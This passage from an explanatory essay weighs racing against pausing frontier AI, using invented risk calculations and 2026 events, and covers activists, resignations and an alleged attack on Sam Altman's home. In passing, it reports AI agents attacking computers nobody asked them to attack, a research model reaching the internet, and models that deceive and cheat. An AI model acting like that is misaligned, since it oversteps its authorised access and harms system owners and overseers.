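Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are too great to give up, and companies can build AI safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. In January 2026 he thought even slowing down substantially was unrealistic. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quotes him calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all.

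By September, Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which could make progress too fast for people to control. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over machines across the whole internet.

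He also explains what companies would do with the extra time, a question that people who asked for a pause in 2023 had struggled to answer. Models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can look for the causes. He thinks another year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, slowing down would make a catastrophe less likely, which the size of the stakes alone cannot show.

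His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones that each side could verify. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

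Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. An agreement among the leading companies could protect them from competitors, which is a good reason for someone other than these companies to set the pace. But it doesn't show that the present pace is safe, and Karpf thinks an unrestrained race is likely to end very badly.

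### Keeping the strongest models in few hands

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have also debated whether to stop releasing their most powerful models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, who said many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some staff think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models entirely. Another option is for the companies to use the best models internally and offer outsiders only specific products built on them, for example in science or mathematics.

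Keeping a model inside a company can keep criminals from using it, but the model can still do damage outside. The Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI had not released. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If the company also uses the model to build its successor, the race may speed up where the public can't see it.

A few companies would also gain an advantage over everyone else. Altman and Brockman write that competition helps prevent concentration of power, which is an argument against leaving the best models with two or three firms, including their own.

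### An invented example

Suppose that a careful laboratory is deciding whether to join a race against a less careful rival. All the figures here are invented. If the careful lab leads, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. If the rival leads, it is 20 per cent. The careful lab would have a 60 per cent chance of leading if it joined:

Stay out: 20 per cent

Join: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 per cent

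Joining lowers the risk by six percentage points, so it looks like the responsible choice. But the lab could instead stay out and put its effort into securing a pause. A successful pause would leave a risk of 2 per cent, and a failed attempt would leave the rival in front, with a risk of 20 per cent. If the attempt has a probability *q* of succeeding, the risk is:

2*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 − 18*q*

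This is below 14 per cent when *q* is above one third. The lab should therefore join the race if the pause has a 30 per cent chance of success, but seek the pause if it has a 40 per cent chance.

Now include the stakes. Let *V* be the value of the future if there is no catastrophe, and suppose that nothing of value remains if there is one. The two options are worth:

Join: 0.86 × *V*

Seek a pause: (0.80 + 0.18*q*) × *V*

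Since *V* multiplies both, it cancels when the lab compares them. Whether *V* is eight billion lives or Bostrom's 10¹⁶, the pause needs a chance of success above one third. A lab director who says "we must race, because everything is at stake" therefore still has to defend their probabilities, because the size of the stakes gives no reason to prefer racing to seeking a pause. The same applies to a campaigner who says we must stop because everything is at stake.

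The case for joining also assumes that the careful lab doesn't make the race faster. Suppose its entry frightens the rival into taking fewer precautions and adds six percentage points to the risk, whoever leads. Joining then carries a risk of 14 + 6 = 20 per cent, the same as staying out. If it adds only three points, joining is still better than staying out, but a pause now needs only a one in six chance of success to be better than either.

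Amodei would add that a careful lab also improves its rivals. If its example cut the rival's risk from 20 to 15 per cent, joining would carry a risk of only 12 per cent before any effect on speed:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 per cent

Adding six points for speed brings this to 18 per cent, so joining would again be slightly better than staying out. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record on the whole supports its strategy. He may be right, but nobody can observe how safe or fast the industry would have been without Anthropic.

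Every lab is also tempted to think that it is the careful one. Suppose two labs each make the calculation above, with the other as the dangerous rival, and both join the race. At least one of them is wrong. If the risk is 20 per cent whichever of them leads, neither has made anything safer by joining, and the added speed raises the risk by six percentage points, to 26 per cent.

### Racing while asking for a pause

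A company can build AI and campaign for a pause at the same time. If the careful lab does both and the campaign fails, it still faces the 14 per cent risk of racing instead of the 20 per cent risk of staying out. As long as campaigning has no downside, any chance of success makes doing both better than only racing. This is roughly Amodei's position, and it explains how someone can sincerely ask for a slowdown while building as fast as his rivals.

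But a company that is racing may be less able to bring about a pause. Its rivals may suspect a trick, and its own investors may resist. Suppose the campaign has a 50 per cent chance of success if the lab stays out of the race, but only 20 per cent if it joins:

Campaign from outside: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 per cent

Campaign while racing: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 14 = 11.6 per cent

Staying out is now slightly safer, even though it leaves the lab in a worse position if the campaign fails. The chances could easily be reversed, since governments may pay more attention to a company that understands the technology and has something to lose. Whether building AI makes a pause more or less likely is a political question, and AI experts may be no better than anyone else at answering it.

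### When the size of the future does matter

The value of the future cancels only if the options differ in nothing except the chance of catastrophe. A pause also delays benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a year's pause means 30 million people die of diseases that AI would have cured:

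Counting people alive now: 30 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.4 per cent

Counting 10¹⁶ future people: 30 million / 10¹⁶ = 3 in a billion

If only people alive today count, the pause has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ people, lowering the risk by three in a billion is enough. So the size of the stakes affects how much people should give up for safety, but it doesn't determine whether a pause, a treaty or a careful lab in the lead would be safest.

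The value of the future also fails to cancel when one option would make the future worse. Suppose that leaving the strongest AI to a few companies would cut the risk from 14 to 10 per cent, but would also let them hold on to so much power that the future was worth 6 per cent less. If a future without this concentration is worth 100:

Open race: 0.86 × 100 = 86

Few hands: 0.90 × 94 = 84.6

The open race comes out slightly ahead despite being more dangerous, for the reason MacAskill and Assadi gave for rejecting an authoritarian world government. People who want America to win judge similarly when they accept some extra risk of catastrophe to avoid a future under authoritarian rule. That can be reasonable, but they should say how much extra risk they would accept.

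### Whether two countries could hold back

Each government considering a race also has to guess what the other will do. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. The two assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments act rationally and put their own survival first.

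If both are true, a government that sees its rival about to win has a strong reason to attack before that happens, as some American officers wanted to do to the Soviet Union. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Katzke and Futerman think a race would also make people more likely to lose control of the technology and would undermine liberal democracy. A government in a hurry has less time for safety, and a project that could overpower a foreign army could probably also overpower courts and voters at home.

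They conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which a country would rather have nobody race than win a race, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which it would rather win. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome of a trust dilemma is for one country.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 1 |

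Each government prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that the other will hold back, it does better by holding back when:

4*p* > 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), which is the same as *p* > 1/2

Inspections and other ways of building trust can therefore change what both governments do. But if racing alone scored 5 instead of 3, each government would do better by racing, whatever it expected the other to do. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, and trust wouldn't help, because even a government that was sure its rival would hold back would race. The two governments would need some way to punish cheating.

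Whether the score is 3 or 5 depends largely on how likely the winner is to lose control of what it has built. A government that fears this will see little point in winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Sincere warnings about extinction may therefore make an agreement easier to reach, if leaders in both Washington and Beijing believe them. If only one side does, the other may see the warnings as a chance to get ahead.

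Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is achievable. Amodei is less sure. He wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips. His November essay praises the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would be much less than a treaty, but it could help each government judge whether the other takes the danger seriously.

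### What the companies did in 2026

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused demands from the Pentagon. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the Defense Department then cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Anthropic accepted a loss, but a competitor took its place, as people who argue for building first would expect.

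Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that Anthropic rewrote its safety pledge, saying it would race its rivals rather than delay risky AI. The article also quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI regulation, replying that if companies had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law, "the race dynamic might not have escalated". If Tegmark is right, the companies helped escalate the race that they now give as their reason for building.

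In August, OpenAI and Anthropic drew different conclusions about whether to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes a 186-page report in which Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Anthropic was heavily using a model internally that it had no plans to release.

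Days later OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that new safety monitoring would also add a 20 per cent computing overhead. But OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, and according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it planned to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

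OpenAI took more precautions after the next incident, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and during the pause it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company says that it now trains its most capable models without a live internet connection and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

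Attempts to coordinate produced promises more quickly than rules. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September he might seek a voluntary pause with rival labs. Later that month, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. In November, Amodei proposed writing his speed limit into law, along with requirements for testing and outside evaluators, while Anthropic promised to delay its next training run.

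### Restraint, excuse or both

Beliefs about what is at stake probably contributed both to decisions to slow down and to decisions to keep going. Amodei and Altman cited the dangers of AI when they slowed down, and when Amodei refused to stop, he also cited the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. But either man might have done much the same for other reasons. OpenAI's pauses came after its systems had accessed computers they should not have, and any company whose software does that has to worry about lawsuits, customers and regulators. OpenAI was also so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan, and a pause in training can free up machines to serve customers.

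Commercial motives could equally explain why the companies kept building. Both were preparing to go public, and investors would not have welcomed an indefinite halt. Cases where safety and profit clearly conflict are the most informative. OpenAI says its autumn pause set it back against competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026), and Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead. To judge these claims, outsiders would need to know how much the companies gave up and what they got in return. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon, for example, its app went to the top of Apple's download chart.

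Promises made in advance would be better evidence than explanations given afterwards. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer thought safe AI possible. A company could make such a promise testable by naming the result that would make it stop. Stopping after getting that result, even with a rival ahead, would be strong evidence of restraint, while moving the threshold and pointing to the rival would suggest that the rival was an excuse.

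Comparing companies would help to separate the effect of fearing extinction from that of ordinary caution. If firms whose leaders never mention extinction pause for just as long after similar incidents, the fear probably adds little. Researchers could also check whether a pause slows progress over a whole year, since a company can make up for eleven lost days by training faster afterwards. OpenAI has decided to publish how well its successive models predict text, which might show whether its rate of improvement fell.

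The companies' private discussions would reveal the most, because they would show which projects executives turned down and why. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI began in November to let four outside groups assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Such assessors could learn whether managers who talk about humanity's future in public also talk about it when they set a release date. They would need access to those meetings and the freedom to publish what they heard.

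## How individuals have acted on the belief

People who believe that everything may be at stake have resigned, changed careers, stopped saving for retirement and put off having children. Some have protested, and prosecutors accuse one man of trying to kill someone.

### Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, began research on an atomic bomb in 1939 because he feared that Germany would build one first. He hoped a British or American bomb would deter Hitler from using his. He moved to Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's laboratory in New Mexico, early in 1944. He left late that year, when it became clear that Germany had given up its own project. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds.

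In his essay "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), Rotblat tried to explain why his colleagues stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers.

Joseph Rotblat started work on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany might build one first. Some people now give much the same reason for building AI, that somebody worse might get there first. Rotblat left the project when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb effort. An AI researcher who worries about less careful companies can't leave on the same grounds, because those companies are still building the technology.

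His departure did nothing to stop the bomb, which destroyed Hiroshima eight months later. It did not serve as a warning either, since he had agreed to tell colleagues he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. He had far more influence afterwards, when he signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, helped run the Pugwash organisation for decades, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it.

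### Resigning from an AI company

Jacob Coxon, by contrast, resigned publicly. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, with only the last four months at Anthropic. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

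Coxon gave up money, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. Daniel Kokotajlo provided similar evidence in 2024, when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth as a result, though OpenAI later let him keep them.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped his colleagues justify pressing on. Gizmodo called his warning "not-at-all breaking news", noting that he said he was revealing no secrets.

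People more senior than Coxon had said much the same. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier resignations or joint statements since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. A year later Jan Leike left OpenAI, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned with a warning that "the world is in peril" and reached about a million people. Coxon's post, by comparison, passed 100 million views within days.

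Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more willing to listen by September because most Americans had come to oppose new data centres during the year. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen to true or false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Sharma.

Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A researcher deciding whether to resign cannot count on this kind of response, since Sharma made a similar sacrifice seven months earlier and had a hundredth of the audience.

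Resigning can also change who is left behind. Coxon urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Suppose that 40 of a laboratory's 100 researchers are seriously worried about extinction. Twenty of them resign, and the laboratory replaces them with 20 people of whom only two are worried:

40 − 20 + 2 = 22

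After the resignations and new hires, the laboratory still has 100 researchers, but the number who might object to a dangerous experiment has fallen by almost half. Even so, resignations could reduce the risk if they lead to better laws or make it hard to hire replacements. Someone who stays has to ask whether she has ever changed a decision, because a worried employee who never objects adds little to safety.

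### Changing careers and leaving university

Most people who change their work because of AI risk do so without press coverage, moving from physics or software into safety research or leaving a consultancy to work on policy. In 2025, *Forbes* described a more drastic choice, leaving university. Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, left because she feared that AI might kill her before she could graduate, and became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Adam Kaufman left Harvard to work for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be deceptive.

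Fear of dying before graduation is a weak reason to leave university unless the danger is very great. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent a year, a student starting a four-year degree has a 92 per cent chance of finishing before one happens. A better reason to leave is that the useful work she could do now would come too late in four years. The strength of that reason depends on whether somebody will employ her and how much more she could contribute with a degree. A leave of absence lets her try the work without giving up her place.

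### Saving for a year that may not come

Nate Soares does not pay into his retirement account. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he told *The Atlantic* in 2025. This makes sense for someone as pessimistic as he is, but most people who worry about extinction think it is much less likely than he does.

Consider a woman of 35 who sees a 2 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that would make her savings worthless. Her chance of getting through the next 30 years is:

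0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

Suppose her savings earn 4 per cent a year after inflation. If there is no catastrophe, $10,000 will grow to about $32,400. If she counts the money as worth nothing after a catastrophe, its expected value falls to about $17,700. An account paying just under 2 per cent would give her the same amount if there were no risk of catastrophe. The risk therefore has the same effect as adding about two percentage points to her discount rate, the yearly rate at which she values future money less than money today.

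How much less she should save depends on what she wants from the money. Suppose she is dividing a fixed sum between spending now and spending in retirement, and doubling her spending would be worth as much to her in one period as in the other. If she were certain to reach retirement, she would save half. If her chance of reaching it is *s*, a saved dollar is worth only *s* times as much, and she should save *s* dollars for every dollar she spends now, or *s*/(1 + *s*) of the total.

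| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of reaching year 30 | Share to save |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 74% | 43% |
| 2% | 55% | 35% |
| 5% | 21% | 18% |
| 10% | 4% | 4% |

If the risk is 2 per cent a year, she should cut her saving by less than a third. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade comes to a little over 1 per cent a year. If the danger ended after that decade, someone who put the risk at exactly 10 per cent would have a 90 per cent chance of reaching year 30 and should still save 47 per cent.

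AI could also change what savings are worth. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told *The Atlantic* that he expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw a pension, if people are still around. If AI made everything cheap, savings would matter less. If it mainly destroyed jobs, people with no savings would be the worst off. Someone who is unsure which will happen has a reason to set some money aside, and that reason doesn't depend on how likely she thinks extinction is.

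### Whether to have children

In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 about climate change, 1,000 in each of ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Brazil and the United States. Fifty-nine per cent were very or extremely worried. Fifty-six per cent agreed that climate change made them think humanity was doomed, and 39 per cent said it made them hesitant to have children.

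Even if everyone who was hesitant to have children also thought humanity was doomed, at least 17 per cent of those surveyed must have thought so without being hesitant. Some of them may not have wanted children, but many were probably expressing despair about politics and did not literally expect extinction. "Hesitant" is also vague. It could describe a woman of 25 who has decided against having children or a boy of 16 who has barely thought about it.

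Later studies had similar results. Eric Lewandowski and colleagues surveyed nearly 16,000 Americans of the same ages for a 2024 study, and about half said that climate change made them hesitant to have children. Hope Dillarstone and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2023 and found that in 12 of them, people who were more concerned about the climate wanted fewer children or none.

What people want at 20 is a poor guide to what they do at 35, so Ben Lockwood, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald followed thousands of childless people in Britain to see who later became parents. People with no interest in living in an environmentally friendly way were about 60 per cent more likely to have a child than the most committed environmentalists. The researchers allowed for age, education, marital status and health, but people who recycle and avoid flying may differ from others in ways that surveys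 don't record. Some of them also forgo children to reduce emissions rather than out of fear for the child.

In a 2024 Guardian survey of climate scientists, 17 of 97 women who replied said they had chosen to have fewer children or none because of environmental crises. All 97 had held senior roles in writing United Nations climate reports. Fewer than half of the scientists the newspaper contacted took part.

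The savings example also applies to a child who would otherwise live to 80. If everyone faces a 2 per cent chance of dying in a catastrophe each year, her expected lifespan falls to about 39 years. That is a terrible loss, but it is roughly what parents could expect for a newborn through most of history. People could accept this figure and still disagree about whether to have a child. Some would think it wrong to bring her into such danger, while others would think her life worth having even if it might be short.

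### Distress and burnout

More than 45 per cent of the young people in Hickman's survey said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives, such as their sleep, work or relationships. Those who thought their government was failing to respond tended to be more distressed. The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether disappointment with governments caused the distress. It also did not diagnose anyone, and worry about a real danger is not an illness.

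Much less is known about people who work on AI risk. The evidence is mostly personal accounts of despair and burnout, along with lists of therapists and advice that people in the field have put together for one another. These show that the problem exists, but not how common it is, because people who feel fine have little reason to write about it.

Even a survey that found high rates of burnout among AI safety researchers would leave the cause uncertain. Many work long hours on short grants, and some live and socialise mostly with colleagues, so they can lose friends over an argument at work. A useful study would compare them with other AI researchers who have similar hours and job security but do not expect a catastrophe. It would also follow them over time, because anxious people may be more likely to choose this work.

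### Hunger strikes and blocked doors

People who want AI companies to stop have mostly used ordinary politics. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, organises petitions and public education and rejects illegal protest. One of its American organisers told Fortune (2026) that when somebody attacked Sam Altman's house in April 2026, she was flying to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meet members of Congress.

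A few campaigners have gone as far as hunger strikes. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began one outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked DeepMind's chief executive to promise publicly that the company would stop releasing more powerful models if the other leading companies did the same. Such a promise would have bound DeepMind only if its rivals also stopped, which answers the usual objection that a company stopping alone would fall behind. Neither company agreed to the strikers' demands.

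A hunger strike, like giving up shares, shows that someone is sincere. It endangers only the protester, so it breaks no moral constraint against harming others. But it could pressure companies to give in to whoever is willing to suffer most, whether or not that person is right.

Stop AI, a smaller group, chose civil disobedience. It planned to block the entrance to OpenAI's office with a sit-in on 21 October 2024 and to keep returning until the police stopped releasing its members. In a press release before the protest, the group put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction above 99 per cent. One reader warned that people would check what experts believe and dismiss the group as cranks.

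The protesters hoped to win in court with the necessity defence, which can excuse a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In California, defendants must show that they acted to prevent a significant and imminent evil, reasonably believed the act was necessary, had no adequate legal alternative, and did not cause more harm than they prevented. The protesters could easily show that extinction would be a greater harm than a blocked door, but if that were enough, courts would have to excuse almost any crime meant to prevent extinction. They would find it much harder to show that extinction was imminent, that blocking one company's door would help prevent it, and that petitions and lobbying were inadequate.

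Three members were due to stand trial in November 2025. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes one of them, Sam Kirchner, as saying beforehand that they had a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI from building superintelligence.

### A warning about a missing activist

Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI who had often spoken in favour of nonviolence, disappeared on the morning of a press conference about the trial. Stop AI had said that week that he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that the member feared he might get a weapon. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Friends told *The Atlantic* that he had seemed to be suffering from the strain of believing that AI would soon kill everyone, including his sister.

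No attack followed. Fortune reported in April 2026 that he was still missing. The case is evidence that people close to him thought he might be dangerous, but it isn't evidence that he would have hurt anyone.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The federal case over the April attack rests on an affidavit by FBI agent Villalobos (2026) in *Criminal Complaint*. She wrote it to justify an arrest and included only the facts needed for that. She alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses owned by Altman at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. About an hour and a half later, she says, he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

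Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, kerosene and a document in three parts. In the first part, he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, according to Villalobos. The second part discussed "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

Moreno-Gama faces two federal charges, for attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, a term that includes incendiary devices. California prosecutors have brought eight more charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. Rodríguez (2026) reports in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* that on 8 July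 a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No court had tried the allegations by then.

His public defender says that he was suffering from acute psychosis, and Courthouse News reports that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. But the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said in April that she had seen no evidence of mental illness and that he "understood what he believed his mission to be". Both accounts could be partly true, since a seriously ill person can act on a fear that many healthy people share.

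Two days after the fire, someone in a passing car appeared to shoot near Altman's home. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) called this a second attack in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, but noted that the target was unclear. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm. OpenAI told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing suggested his home was the target. The incident should not count as an attack over AI unless better evidence appears.

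Other violence had different motives. Earlier that month, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Someone angry about electricity bills could write that without having thought about extinction.

### Whether the warnings were to blame

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Jenkins called on the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Some technology executives and investors accused AI critics of inspiring the attack. Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, both of which warn of extinction, condemned the attack the same weekend.

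Moreno-Gama's writings suggest that he feared extinction. About two years before the attack, he joined PauseAI's public Discord server, where people discussed that risk, and he went on to post 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, the group said, but a moderator warned him after one in December 2025 that read "it's time to actually act". KRDO reported that he had also talked elsewhere about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive in 2024. So he may also have taken the idea of killing an executive from a case unrelated to AI.

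One case cannot show whether warnings of extinction make such attacks more common. Violence against executives is rare enough for the numbers to jump by chance. If AI executives could expect one attack a year on average, the probability of two or more in a given year would be:

1 − (e⁻¹ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.26

A year with at least twice the usual number of attacks would therefore occur about once every four years even if nothing had changed.

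To find out whether reading warnings of extinction helps predict violence, researchers would also need to study people who did not attack anyone as closely as those who did. Suppose that six in ten people who attacked technology executives had read such warnings. If six in ten other young men with similar troubles and online habits had read them too, knowing who had read them would not help predict who became violent.

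Threats are more common than attacks, so they would be easier to study. Coxon's posts reached a very large audience within a few days, and researchers could compare threats before and after them. If threats against AI executives rose from 200 a month to 300, while threats against other technology executives rose from 200 to 210, there would be an increase of 90 to explain. Anger about data centres was also high that month, so the researchers would have to count how many threats mentioned extinction. Even then, they might miss somebody who thought about a warning for a year before acting.

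### Giving frightened people something to do

According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), PauseAI argues that people with legitimate fears about AI need peaceful ways to act on them, and that without these, more of them may act alone and without support. PauseAI also calls attacks "morally wrong" in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*.

The idea is plausible, and it fits the survey in which anger was associated with support for violence mainly among people who thought politicians ignored them. But Kirchner had founded a peaceful group, and Moreno-Gama had access to the server of another, PauseAI, for two years, though PauseAI says he had no other involvement. A group that talks every day about extinction might calm some members and make others more desperate.

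Groups like these can at least notice when someone is becoming dangerous. A moderator challenged Moreno-Gama on a chat server four months before the attack, but the warning did not stop whoever threw the bomb. When Kirchner disappeared, Stop AI made its fears public, and another campaigner against AI risk warned the companies' security teams by phone.
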